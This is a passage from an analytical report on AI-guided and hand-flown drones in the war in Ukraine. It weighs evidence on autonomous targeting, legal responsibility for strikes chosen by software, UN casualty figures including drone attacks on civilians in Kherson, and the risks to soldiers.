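Still, this may be the easiest of the four cases to settle. Settling the V2U or Molniya cases would require Russia to open its files, but Kyiv and Aero Center could check their own. If the test happened as described, somebody prepared the software, approved the flight and looked at the reconnaissance.

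### The Kyiv strikes of 2 December 2026

On 2 December a Russian jet-powered drone hit a car park beside Kyiv's National Opera. It burned more than ten cars and damaged the German embassy across the street, according to vlasti.net's *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей на базі ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. Kryzhanivska (2026) wrote in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that the drones used against Kyiv that day had "an autonomous guidance system".

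That phrase could mean navigating by camera, homing in on an object an operator picked, or searching for targets without an operator. Molfar and AIN treat these as separate functions. Their study went online before the strike, so it can describe what Russian engineers were building but not what was aboard the drone that hit the car park. Nobody has published an examination of that drone's wreckage.

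Vlasti.net reports Beskrestnov as saying that, when jammed, such a drone keeps searching for a target "while it has fuel" under the standard program, and strikes anywhere under another. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (2026) attributes a similar warning to him. Only the first program needs software that can recognise a target. A drone that loses its way and dives into whatever is below has not meaningfully selected a car park as its target.

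Another good explanation is that people were flying the drones. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, reported in October that Russia was linking drones through mesh networks, in which each aircraft passes on radio signals for others. This lets a pilot far away watch live video from a drone over Kyiv. Russia released footage on 29 September after a drone hit the city's Inkom business centre. Beskrestnov said a second drone had circled nearly three kilometres above the building, relaying the signal and filming.

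A strike deep inside a city therefore isn't evidence that the drone had no pilot. Both explanations can also be correct, if a pilot flies the drone until jamming cuts the link and the software then searches for a target. To find out which happened on 2 December, examiners would need to know whether the drone had a mesh radio and, if so, when it last received a command.

The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin has argued that Russia is using Kyiv as a test range for AI guidance. Kryzhanivska cites his estimate that 60 to 65 jet-powered drones flew at the city in daylight over 48 hours. Daylight helps a camera recognise objects and also helps a human pilot, so the timing fits AI guidance and human control equally well.

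The number of deaths is also unclear. Euromaidan Press' *Russia "terrorizes Kyiv" with attack drones in broad daylight, killing nine* (2026) reports nine deaths in its headline. But according to vlasti.net, a cruise missile killed six people in Kharkiv on the same day, so the nine may include people who were not killed by drones. Present evidence does not justify counting the nine as victims of AI targeting. A later examination of wreckage could change the assessment of this case more easily than that of the other three.

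### Who is responsible when software selects the target

If software did choose the victims, someone still has to answer for their deaths. According to Small Wars Journal, it becomes less clear whether the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state is accountable.

In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that in some cases nobody could fairly be blamed. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that a just war requires that someone can be responsible for such deaths, because accepting responsibility is part of what people owe even to their enemies.

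Sparrow then ruled out each candidate. The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits, and they could not predict or control every choice of a machine that learns from experience. The commander gave an order, but the order did not determine whom the machine attacked, so holding the commander responsible would be unfair. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, since it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons. He compared the weapons with child soldiers, who can act independently of their commanders without being fully responsible for what they do.

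Sparrow's argument depends on how independent the machine is. He accepted that a commander can take responsibility for an ordinary weapon that sometimes goes astray, as artillery does. He sees a gap in responsibility when the machine acts on reasons of its own, so that its actions no longer follow from what its users intended. A small recognition network trained to find propane tanks is far from that, because if it finds one and steers into it, it has done what people built it to do.

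In the Zaporizhzhia case, people made several decisions that an investigator could examine separately:

- The mission planner chose a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming test drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. If the station was a civilian object, directing the drone at it was unlawful whichever tank the software picked. If the Russian army can show that the station was supplying Ukrainian forces, the case turns on the expected harm to civilians and the precautions.
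- The operator launched the drone, perhaps knowing only its route. An operator who knew that the destination was civilian is in a different position from one who received a sealed mission file.
- The developers chose propane tanks as something to attack. An engineer who did this for a weapon meant for cities knew much more about its purpose than Nvidia, which sold a general-purpose computer that reached Russia through others.
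- The commander approved testing an experimental weapon over a populated area, with no way to stop it after launch. That decision could be reckless even if the software had never made a mistake before.

The main reply to Sparrow from the law of war is that commanders can be responsible for releasing a weapon that cannot reliably distinguish civilians, even if they don't control each choice of target. The philosopher Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that the people who set limits on how an autonomous weapon acts, above all its commanders, share responsibility for it. On this view, Sparrow was wrong to look for one person who controlled everything, because armies routinely divide both control and responsibility.

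Lawyers often call this command responsibility, but the legal doctrine is narrower. Under Additional Protocol I, superiors are responsible if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that a subordinate was going to commit a breach, and they did not take feasible steps to prevent it. Software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to show that a human subordinate broke the law, or charge the commander for the commander's own decision to attack.

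Prosecutors can charge commanders and officials without identifying who steered each weapon. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian commanders and officials over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. The warrants are for people who had authority over the campaign rather than the soldiers who entered the coordinates.

A gap in criminal liability remains for real accidents. Suppose a commander tests a weapon carefully and uses it on an empty road with good reason to expect no civilians, but the software mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier. Nobody was reckless or intended to attack the ambulance, so there may be no crime to prosecute. The same is true of some human mistakes. The Kabul inquiry found no violation of the law of war, although the strike killed ten civilians.

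State responsibility covers more of these cases. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. A claimant must show that the state's forces broke the law, but not which officer, engineer or line of code was at fault. In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued for going further, with a system of "war torts" that would make states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when no individual had committed a war crime.

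Sparrow could still object that a payment from a treasury is not the same as a person accepting responsibility for a death. State responsibility also works slowly, and a government may deny the attack or refuse to pay. But state responsibility gives armies a financial reason to test their weapons, and they can't escape it by pointing out that many people shared the decision. For drones with narrow AI, the replies to Sparrow seem stronger than his argument. In practice, investigators more often struggle to prove who made which decision than to find anyone who made one.

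### Records that would settle these cases

The most useful record of the Zaporizhzhia strike would be a complete copy of the memory from the drone that killed the three people, with proof of its origin. Ukrainian investigators could photograph the module's serial number at the site, copy its memory in front of outside witnesses and publish a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the copy. Independent specialists could then check the officials' description of the software without Ukraine having to publish it.

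A detection log would show whether the software had selected a tank before the crash. If there is no log, specialists could run the recovered software on video filmed along the same approach. If it repeatedly marks a tank before the drone reaches the wall, that would support the official account. If the building hides the tanks all the way to the wall, the software could hardly have chosen one, and the investigation should focus on navigation.

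Such logs need little storage. If software writes 200 bytes for each of 30 frames a second, the last minute of a flight takes up 360 kilobytes, less than many photographs. It is harder to preserve the log when the drone explodes. A drone with a link can send the log back as it flies, but one without a link may destroy the only copy.

The army that launches the drone should therefore keep a second set of records on the ground. The mission file should record the software version, the permitted time, who chose the area and the classes of target, and what the drone was to do if it lost contact or found nothing. This file would show who set the limits, but not what happened in the air. Who set the limits matters more for responsibility when no one could intervene later.

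For supervised strikes, investigators also need the operator's video, every command with its time, and the time the link failed. A command at 14:03:10 to attack a truck, followed by a lock on the same truck two seconds later, is good evidence that a person selected it. If the log shows a lock at 14:03:10 and a human approval at 14:03:11, the software proposed the target first. Investigators would then have to work out how much the operator could have checked in one second.

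Armies will resist handing over these records during a war because they reveal how the weapons work. They could deposit sealed copies with an independent inspector, who would open them after a strike that may have killed civilians. Russia is unlikely to agree to this soon, and it could begin encrypting its drones' memory. If it did, investigators in Ukraine would learn less from each new wreck than they apparently did in Zaporizhzhia, where anyone who recovered the memory could read it.

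## Measuring the harm to civilians

Examining one drone can help explain how three people died in Zaporizhzhia, but finding out whether civilians in general are safer now that armies have added AI to their drones requires casualty counts from many attacks. For Ukraine, the main counts come from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU), which counts anyone killed or injured as a casualty.

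### How monitors verify and sort casualties

For HRMMU's *Deadly Drones* (2025), a bulletin on short-range drones, monitors visited Kherson and other places near the front. They interviewed survivors, witnesses, medical staff and local officials, and identified where more than 100 online videos from Russian drones were filmed. The UN human rights office counts a case only when such evidence gives it reasonable grounds to believe that the event happened and that the victim was a civilian. The United Nations' *Guidance on Casualty Recording* says that monitors often cannot reach the site, but that the method is still reliable enough to measure change.

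Verifying civilian deaths takes time. On 2 November 2026, bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha, in south-eastern Ukraine, where people had gathered to receive aid. Two weeks later, Ukrainian authorities put the deaths at 72, with four people missing. HRMMU's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026) reports that the monitors had by then confirmed that dozens of the dead were civilians and were still checking the rest.

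The published totals are therefore minimums, and they tend to grow. *At least 15,000 civilian casualties documented in Ukraine in 2026* (Pieder, 2026) reports the UN human rights chief's figure of 15,280 casualties for January to August 2026. Adding the figures first published for September and October gives 20,066, which is 109 fewer than HRMMU's own total for the ten months, presumably because the monitors had since confirmed more of the older cases.

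HRMMU sorts casualties by weapon. Its "short-range drones" category covers small, remote-controlled aircraft that fly up to about 30 kilometres from their operator, including FPV drones and quadcopters that drop grenades. It puts Shaheds and similar drones in a "long-range weapons" category with cruise and ballistic missiles.

Neither category records whether AI was involved. A hand-flown FPV drone and one that steered itself after locking onto a target are counted the same way. The monthly summary does not even separate drones from missiles in the long-range category. A Molniya without an operator link, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, does not fit the definition of a short-range drone well, because the definition assumes that somebody is flying it. Changes in these figures are therefore not evidence about AI unless someone can link individual casualties to what the software did.

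The human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), ODIHR, also monitors the war. Its *Civilian casualties rise sharply in Ukraine* (2026) reported that verified casualties in government-held territory from December 2025 to May 2026 were 45 percent higher than in the same period a year earlier. It attributed the rise mainly to long-range strikes, but also to growing use of short-range drones near the front. ODIHR interviewed 107 survivors and witnesses for the report, far too few to produce a national count, so the 45 percent figure probably rests largely on UN data. ODIHR's methods are also similar to the UN's, since its *Ukraine Monitoring Initiative Methodology* (2026) follows the UN's monitoring manual. The agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker confirmation than two separate counts would provide.

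### The figures to October 2026

At least 372 civilians died and 1,981 were injured in Ukraine in October 2026, according to HRMMU's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), the newest monthly report. That is 95 percent more casualties than in October 2025. The last row before the total is the remainder after subtracting the figures for the weapons that the summary lists.

| Weapon, October 2026 | Killed | Injured | Share of casualties |
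| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 | 55% |
| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 | 19% |
| Glide bombs dropped by aircraft | 92 | 331 | 18% |
| Everything else | 35 | 162 | 8% |
| Total | 372 | 1,981 | 100% |

From January to October, HRMMU verified 2,957 deaths and 17,218 injuries. The total was more than twice the figure for 2024 and 63 percent higher than in the same months of 2025, with injuries up 68 percent and deaths up 39 percent.

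The yearly figures for short-range drones come from HRMMU's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026). The September figure comes from EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026), a news summary of the UN's report for that month.

| Short-range drones | Killed | Injured | Casualties per month | Share of all casualties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
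| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 | 146 | 16% |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 | 322 | 26% |
| September 2026 | No separate figure | No separate figure | 562 | 23% |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | 448 | 19% |

The monthly number of civilian casualties from short-range drones roughly tripled between 2024 and October 2026. Their share of all civilian casualties has fallen since 2025 only because long-range weapons and glide bombs now hurt many more people. In June 2026, short-range drones caused more civilian casualties than in any earlier month of the war, according to HRMMU's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

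The drop from September to October may have little to do with drones. Kherson region, where most of the early victims lived, had only 6 deaths and 105 injuries from all weapons in October. HRMMU thinks a local ceasefire around Oleshky, on the Russian-held side of the river, may partly explain the low numbers. While it lasted, the monitors recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the region, only from mines.

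The figures are much less reliable for people living under Russian control. In October, HRMMU verified 12 deaths and 18 injuries in occupied territory, while Russian authorities reported at least 90 deaths and 306 injuries there. They also reported 59 deaths and 402 injuries inside Russia. HRMMU has no access to either area and could not verify most of these claims. If all 396 reported casualties in occupied territory were civilians and included the 30 that HRMMU had verified, the October total for Ukraine would be about 16 percent higher.

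The Russian figures are also not consistently broken down by weapon. Ukrainian drone footage from occupied areas was not public when HRMMU prepared *Deadly Drones*, so the monitors could not examine it as they had examined Russian videos. They still attributed 61 deaths and 282 injuries in occupied territory to short-range drones by the end of April 2025, 11 percent of all casualties from these weapons. The victims included bus passengers in Horlivka and a paramedic in an ambulance. In the cases HRMMU reviewed in occupied territory, the vehicles showed no sign of military use.

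### Kherson, where the pilots could see their victims

Ukraine controls the right bank of the Dnipro, where the city of Kherson lies, and Russian forces hold the left bank. From July 2024, Russian drone crews began to attack people on the right bank systematically, as they walked, cycled, drove or waited for a bus. By the end of April 2025, HRMMU had verified 179 deaths and 1,481 injuries from short-range drones in Kherson region, more than half of all the casualties it had verified from such drones in Ukraine.

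The UN Human Rights Council set up the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine to investigate crimes in the war. For its report *They are hunting us* (2025), investigators interviewed 91 people from the region and examined more than 300 videos, 124 of which they matched to a location. Many came from the attacking drones' cameras and had appeared on Russian Telegram channels, often with music. They show drones chasing people in civilian clothes and dropping explosives on them. In some attacks on cars, the operator waited until the car had stopped and the passengers were opening the doors.

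A 68-year-old man told the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) that on 8 October 2024 he was driving home from buying vegetables when he noticed a drone behind his car. He stopped, got out, pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands to show he was unarmed. The operator dropped a shell on him, and he survived with injuries.

He gestured on the assumption that the pilot wanted to avoid hitting a civilian, but the channels that posted the videos had marked parts of Kherson as a "red zone" and warned that "any movement is a target". A commander's limits on where a crew may attack are supposed to protect civilians, but in the red zone a person became a target just by being there.

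Mistakes could explain some of the attacks at most. HRMMU found footage of armed people in uniform using unmarked civilian vehicles on the Ukrainian side, and evidence that Russian soldiers used civilian cars and clothes on the Russian side, so a pilot might mistake a family's car for a military one. HRMMU also suggests that operators may have taken men for soldiers. Men made up about two-thirds of the casualties from short-range drones, compared with 50 to 55 percent of those from other weapons in Kherson region. None of this explains attacks on marked ambulances, or a second munition dropped on an elderly couple who were lying wounded in their hayfield.

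HRMMU wrote cautiously that some incidents "may amount to" deliberate attacks on civilians, and it could not establish who ran the Telegram channels. The Commission linked the channels to Russian army units and concluded that the footage left no doubt that the pilots intended to target civilians. It found that the attacks were war crimes and, because they were part of a coordinated policy, also the crime against humanity of murder.

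Units choose which videos to publish, so the footage is good evidence of intent in the attacks it shows but cannot establish what share of all Russian drone strikes were aimed at civilians. The interviews help here because many victims had no connection with a published video. *Killzone* (2025), by the Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds, also draws on 39 in-depth interviews with survivors and witnesses of short-range drone attacks along about 400 kilometres of the lower Dnipro.

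In October 2025, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) reported the same pattern along more than 300 kilometres of the river, in three regions. Local authorities had counted over 200 deaths and 2,000 injuries since July 2024. Drones often hit the same house several times, then stayed overhead while it burned, which kept neighbours and firefighters away. An ambulance service in Kherson region had a damaged vehicle repaired, and a drone hit that vehicle again after 12 days. The Commission concluded that the attacks also amounted to forcible transfer of the population, since thousands had fled.

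Russia did not answer the Commission's questions. The Commission also tried to investigate Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones attacked civilians in occupied areas. It could not enter those areas, and the former residents it interviewed had not witnessed such attacks, so it reached no conclusion.

All the drone types that the Commission documented in these attacks carried live cameras. Most were modified commercial quadcopters or FPV drones, later joined by Molniyas. Some Molniyas may have used software to follow a target after lock, but the Commission describes people watching the video and choosing the victims, so these strikes were fully supervised. The pilots had a good view, usually in daylight, and could have called off an attack until the last moments. They had the information that Article 36 asks for and took a deliberate action to attack, but there was no one who would hold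 them to account.

A live picture therefore protects civilians only if the person watching wants to spare them or fears punishment for harming them. In Kherson, the picture helped pilots find people. Residents told both bodies that they went out when it was cloudy or foggy, or stayed under trees, hoping to be harder to spot.

Commanders could have stopped the attacks by supervising their drone crews. In July 2025, Colonel General Mikhail Teplinsky, whose forces include the units the Commission identified, told Russia's defence minister about a new control system that let his forces use drones "according to a unified plan" and track their use. An army with such a system can find out which crews are hitting ambulances. The Commission reported in May that it had found no information that the Russian authorities had taken any steps to stop the attacks.

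### Sudan and Burkina Faso

Smaller wars rarely have a monitoring mission that can count casualties each month, so the evidence usually concerns single attacks. On 4 December 2025, drones struck a kindergarten in Kalogi, in Sudan's South Kordofan state, and then the hospital where people were taking the wounded. The World Health Organization, which records attacks on health care, counted 114 deaths, including 63 children. Local officials blamed the Rapid Support Forces. The attack killed more civilians in a day than short-range drones killed in Ukraine in all of October 2026.

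Burkina Faso's government used military drones to attack two crowded markets and a funeral between August and November 2023. One of the markets was just across the border in Mali. Human Rights Watch investigated using interviews, photographs, video and satellite images, and reported in January 2024 that the strikes had killed at least 60 civilians. State media had presented the strikes as successful attacks on Islamist fighters.

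Human Rights Watch identified the aircraft in Burkina Faso as Bayraktar TB2s, which are remotely piloted. No public evidence suggests that AI selected the targets in either country. Accurate weapons hit crowds because somebody aimed at the crowd, or aimed at a few fighters and accepted or overlooked the crowd. A market is easy to recognise from the air, so a sharper image would probably not have helped, but an independent person with the power to refuse the strike might have.

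### Whether better guidance reduces the harm

Supporters of AI guidance argue that a drone that reliably hits the chosen target will kill fewer bystanders. Critics answer that cheap and accurate drones lead armies to attack more often. Both can be right, because the total harm is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike, and guidance can reduce the harm per strike while increasing the number of strikes.

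Suppose a unit launches 1,000 unguided FPV drones and 15 percent hit the target the pilot chose. In 4 percent of the hits, the pilot has mistaken civilians for soldiers, and 1 percent of the misses hurt a bystander. Now suppose guidance raises the hit rate to 75 percent, the middle of the range CSIS reported, and the other two percentages stay the same.

| | Launches | Hits | Hits on civilians by mistake | Misses that hurt a bystander | Total strikes harming civilians |
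| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without guidance | 1,000 | 150 | 6 | 8.5 | 14.5 |
| With guidance, same number of hits | 200 | 150 | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| With guidance, same number of launches | 1,000 | 750 | 30 | 2.5 | 32.5 |

In this invented example, guidance cuts the harm by more than half if the army stops at 150 hits. If the army goes on launching 1,000 drones, the harm more than doubles, because guidance also helps drones hit the targets that pilots choose by mistake. The harm is the same with or without guidance at about 446 guided launches. Guidance does not change the 4 percent, which depends on identification and rises to nearly 100 percent for a crew that is hunting civilians.

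There is some evidence that small, accurate weapons do less damage per strike than large ones. The bombs on the school in Komyshuvakha killed 72 people in one attack, by the Ukrainian count, while short-range drones killed 68 civilians in all of October. But the drones' smaller explosive charges, which don't require AI, may explain most of that difference. Precision can also make a small charge deadlier. *Deadly Drones* describes munitions that fell through the roof ventilation hatches of moving buses.

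HRMMU found that innovations in targeting "have not increased civilian protection", although it accepts that they have made drones more precise and that cameras ought to help a pilot tell a civilian from a soldier. This finding covers short-range drones in general. HRMMU did not compare drones with AI guidance to drones without it.

Casualties from all weapons in Ukraine rose by 3,430 between 2024 and 2025, and short-range drones account for 2,111 of that increase. Casualties from all other weapons also rose, by about 14 percent, so these totals are not evidence that short-range drones simply replaced more destructive weapons. Russia might have fired more artillery and killed more people without the drones, but nobody can observe that.

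The argument that the number of drones drives the harm has better support. HRMMU attributes the spread of short-range drones since 2024 to their low cost and accuracy. Ukraine bought thousands of FPV drones in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024, and both armies expanded their use. The front along the lower Dnipro hardly moved for almost three years, so a ground offensive there does not explain why the attacks became more frequent.

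Two other things changed as drones became cheaper, however. Their range grew from about 10 to about 30 kilometres, which put more towns within reach, and systematic attacks began around Kherson in July 2024. Casualties doubled that month, and a decision to hunt civilians explains such a sudden jump better than a gradual fall in price does. The Oleshky ceasefire also suggests that the decision mattered, since casualties from attacks in the region stopped while the drones and their software presumably stayed the same. Cheap drones made it possible to carry out that decision on the scale seen in Kherson.

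Russia launched ten times as many long-range missiles and loitering munitions in June 2025 as in June 2024, according to UN figures in Ukrinform's *June becomes deadliest month for civilians in Ukraine* (2025). Civilian casualties from all weapons rose by only 30 percent between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. The periods do not match exactly, but harm per launch almost certainly fell. Better air defence or a larger share of decoys and small warheads could account for this, so the fall is not evidence of more careful targeting.

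Casualty counts from Ukrainian strikes are weak evidence that drones are precise. Ukraine's count of confirmed drone hits almost doubled between January and June 2026, while HRMMU verified fewer civilian casualties in occupied territory in that half-year than in 2025. If both figures are accurate, Ukraine was hitting far more targets and harming fewer civilians. But HRMMU verified only 30 casualties there in October, when Russian authorities reported 396, so a small change in how much information reaches the monitors could explain the fall. Russia reported 121 percent more civilian casualties on its own territory in the first half of 2026, but that figure comes from a party to the war and covers all weapons, so it is as hard to use as the Ukrainian count.

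### Data that would separate precision from volume

Casualty counts include only the strikes that hurt someone. To measure harm per strike, researchers also need records of the strikes that hurt nobody, which only armies have. For every launch, they would need the place and time, whether guidance software was on, what the operator selected, what the drone hit, and whether anyone checked the site afterwards. They would also need the number of launches each unit made before and after it received the software.

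If guidance spares civilians, harm per launch should fall in units that receive it and stay about the same in similar units that do not. If cheaper hits lead to more attacks, units with guidance should launch more drones or start to attack targets they used to ignore, such as single vehicles far behind the front. An army that receives its guidance modules in batches could draw lots to decide which of several similar units gets them first. Otherwise the best crews, or the crews in the emptiest areas, might get them first, which would skew the comparison.

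By a rough calculation, such a study would need about 1,300 attacks with guidance and 1,300 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of the casualty rate. This assumes that each casualty occurs independently and that attacks without guidance cause 3.6 casualties per 100. That rate comes from figures reported in August 2024 by the governor of Kherson region, who counted about 3,300 Russian drone attacks in thirty days, in which 7 people died and 112 were injured.

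Civilian casualties come in clusters. For example, the attack on a workers' bus in Marhanets in April 2025 killed 10 people and injured 57. Where there are few civilians, harm is rarer and harder to measure. A study of this harm might need tens of thousands of launches, but by June 2026 Ukraine alone was recording that many drone hits every week or two.

Crews often cannot see whom they have hurt, so their logs would understate the harm. Monitors know who the victims are but not what the software did. Matching the two sets of records by place and time would give a fuller account than either alone. In 2025, HRMMU recommended that armies systematically assess their short-range drone operations afterwards and use the findings to revise their tactical guidance. An army that did this and recorded whether software was guiding the drone would already have most of the data needed to measure the harm.

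## The risk to soldiers

Armies justify using drones partly by the lives saved among their own soldiers. CSIS found that the Ukrainian military's central aim was to take its soldiers out of direct combat, since Russia has many more people to send. A machine that carries ammunition or attacks a trench can spare soldiers from going themselves. But enemy drones have made supply roads, ambulances and pilots' shelters much more dangerous than they were in 2022.

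### How many casualties drones cause

The most widely quoted estimate is that drones caused less than 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and 70 to 80 percent in 2025. It comes from *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), and spread through news reports such as Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). The only source the study cites for it is an interview with Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, who commands a Ukrainian drone-control platoon. Yabchanka knows the front, but a platoon commander cannot count casualties across the whole war.

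A Latvian intelligence service, the Constitution Protection Bureau, gives the same range for the killed and wounded of both armies. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) does not explain how the bureau arrived at the figure, which may come from secret information or from the number already in circulation. Another Ifri study attributes 60 to 70 percent of all losses to drones, but that figure includes equipment.

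The best medical evidence comes from Russian army doctors, who interviewed about 6,000 wounded soldiers for a study in the defence ministry's medical journal. Drones had injured more than 75 percent of them, artillery 20 percent and small arms 4 percent, according to *Three Quarters of Russian Military Injuries in Positional Warfare Are From UAVs* (2025), an article by the Russian exile news site IStories. The study covered only periods when neither side was on the offensive, and the doctors' earlier study of soldiers wounded in assaults did not count drone injuries separately. A second Russian medical paper, Kasimov's *Impact of combat conditions on casualties and surgical care*, also attributes three-quarters of hospital patients' injuries to drones, though the two studies may share some patients.

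Doctors can interview only survivors, and drones may account for a different share of deaths than of injuries. A Ukrainian military medicine group posted figures attributing 26.3 percent of combat deaths from January to September 2024 to FPV drones. Shertz, an emergency physician who runs a medical training business, warns in *FPV Drone Casualties in Ukraine* that the group did not explain how it collected the data or how many casualties it covered. The figures also leave out drones that drop bombs, and they predate the large increase in drone use in 2025. They don't disprove the higher estimates, but they are a reason not to assume that drones cause the same share of deaths as of injuries.

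Better data may not exist. Most people interviewed for *Qualitative assessment of combat-related injury patterns and injury prevention in Ukraine* (2025) said there was no formal process for using data to prevent injuries, and the paper called for a trauma registry.

Even a reliable estimate of the share of casualties caused by drones would not show how dangerous the war is for a soldier. Suppose a unit had 100 casualties in 2022, 10 of them from drones. If it had 100 again in 2025, 75 of them from drones, drones would have caused more of the casualties but the overall danger would be the same. If other weapons still caused 90 casualties and drones caused 75 percent of the total, the unit would have had 360 casualties. The estimates also do not separate AI-assisted drones from hand-flown ones.

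### Moving and supplying troops under drones

Soldiers use the name "kill zone" for the strip along the front that drones watch almost constantly. In 2025, Ukrainian drones could systematically attack Russian forces in a belt about 30 kilometres deep, according to *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a study for the British defence institute RUSI. NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) reported that by October 2026 the zone extended 16 to 32 kilometres on either side of the line. Since late 2025, Russia has also been attacking supply lines farther back, in a campaign that ISW defines as reaching 100 to 120 kilometres behind the front.

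The danger is greatest near the front. In Ukrainian military statistics that Watling reviewed, most FPV kills in 2025 happened within 3 kilometres of Ukraine's forward positions, on either side. A driver 25 kilometres back faces a smaller risk than an infantryman, but that risk hardly existed when the war began.

A Ukrainian brigade spokesman told NPR that one group of soldiers took four hours to walk one kilometre because they had to hide whenever they heard a drone. Darkness now gives little protection, since thermal cameras detect body heat. Vehicles fare worse. In the first 24 days of August 2025, Ukrainian reconnaissance detected 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the entire front, compared with 470 on the southern part alone in May 2023. According to Watling, Russia then began to use more armour again, but for deliberate attacks rather than routinely.

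A Ukrainian serviceman said in a statement collected by ISW that Russian forces were hitting two or three Ukrainian vehicles a day on one road near Pokrovsk in July 2025, and that soldiers had begun to carry supplies on foot. Soldiers who walk don't risk losing a vehicle, but they spend longer in the open and can carry much less.

Drones have also allowed Ukraine to keep fewer soldiers at the front. The analyst Rob Lee told NPR that in many places it has fewer than 10 soldiers per mile, mostly underground, who act as spotters for drone crews farther back. At that density, fewer than 7,000 soldiers would hold the whole 700-mile line. This exposes fewer soldiers, but those who remain are more isolated, and travelling to and from their positions, or to a surgeon, has become one of the most dangerous parts of their work.

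### Waiting for evacuation

Military doctors long aimed to get badly wounded soldiers to treatment within a "golden hour". Colonel Viacheslav Kurinnyi, chief doctor at a military hospital in Kharkiv, told Reuters in February 2026 that the average time had risen above three days. One patient had worn a tourniquet for more than two months. Russian doctors reported in 2025 that their army's evacuation time had tripled to 14.5 hours. The figures come from different periods and may measure different journeys, so they do not show which army evacuates faster.

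In The Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine's drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive*, Ukrainian medics say that vehicles often have to stop 10 to 20 kilometres short of the forward positions. Soldiers carrying a wounded comrade move slowly, and one drone strike can injure several people. A medic with the call sign Winnie estimated that 80 percent of the wounded whom timely evacuation might have saved had died at the front. The estimate reflects one medic's experience, and nobody has published the records needed to check it.

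The delay also makes the hospital data misleading. Kasimov reports that the share of minor wounds rose by 49.9 percent, while the share of severe and extremely severe wounds fell by 15.4 percent. But in Ukrinform's *Fewer wounded soldiers returning to duty due to FPV drone injuries*, Ukraine's chief military surgeon, Humeniuk, described drone injuries as wounds to several parts of the body at once, with heavy bleeding and a higher death rate.

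Both accounts can be true if the worst injured die before they reach a hospital. Suppose 30 of every 100 wounded soldiers have severe injuries. If 27 of those 30 and all 70 of the others survive the journey, 28 percent of the hospital's patients are severe cases. If only 10 of the 30 survive, the share falls to 12.5 percent, and injuries appear milder even though soldiers were wounded just as badly. A battalion's chief medical officer told The Kyiv Independent that most soldiers who reach the first treatment point are lightly hurt because the worst injured die on the way.

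Some evidence suggests that drones also change where on the body soldiers are wounded. In *Medicine in the drone age*, Spilsbury, Miles and colleagues report more injuries to the head, neck and ears. In the 2024 Ukrainian figures, 22 percent of FPV casualties who arrived alive had head or neck injuries. Shertz compares this with 25 percent of American wounded in the Second World War and 15 percent in Vietnam, so the pattern may be less new than it seems. *The Evolution of Terrorism-Related Injuries in the Sahel* still warns of more head, neck and chest wounds as armed drones spread in the region, where evacuation is already slow.

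### Drone crews as priority targets

An FPV pilot several kilometres behind the front is safer from rifle fire than an infantryman. But a single crew can attack soldiers and vehicles day after day, so killing that crew protects many people on the other side. Watling found that Russian forces systematically look for Ukrainian drone crews and attack them with artillery, glide bombs and drones. The surviving crews have to move back, so their drones can't reach as far into Russian-held territory, and Russian infantry can advance with fewer drones watching them.

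Drone crews find it hard to avoid detection. A reconnaissance team's equipment can weigh 1.5 tonnes, and FPV pilots have to stay in one place while they fly. Radio signals can reveal where they are, though Russian forces have also found pilots who used fibre-optic cables instead of radio.

In an opinion article about attacks by Rubicon, Russia's elite drone unit, The Cipher Brief reported that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. The article does not name the brigade or say how many operators it had, and a small unit can lose 70 percent of its pilots in one strike on a shelter. Individual cases are better documented. Andriy Meskov, a Ukrainian drone pilot, told Reuters that a drone followed him and two comrades into a building, bounced off his helmet and exploded near his leg, shattering his knee.

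Mykhailo Fedorov said while he was defence minister that Ukraine needed to remove drone operators from the battlefield, and the near-term plan was to let them pilot drones from anywhere in the country. This would protect them from most short-range weapons. It could also bring the danger closer to civilians, because a soldier who pilots attack drones is still a lawful target when working from an office in Lviv. Russia would still be legally required to weigh the expected harm to everyone else in the building, but its record in Kherson gives little reason to expect that it would.

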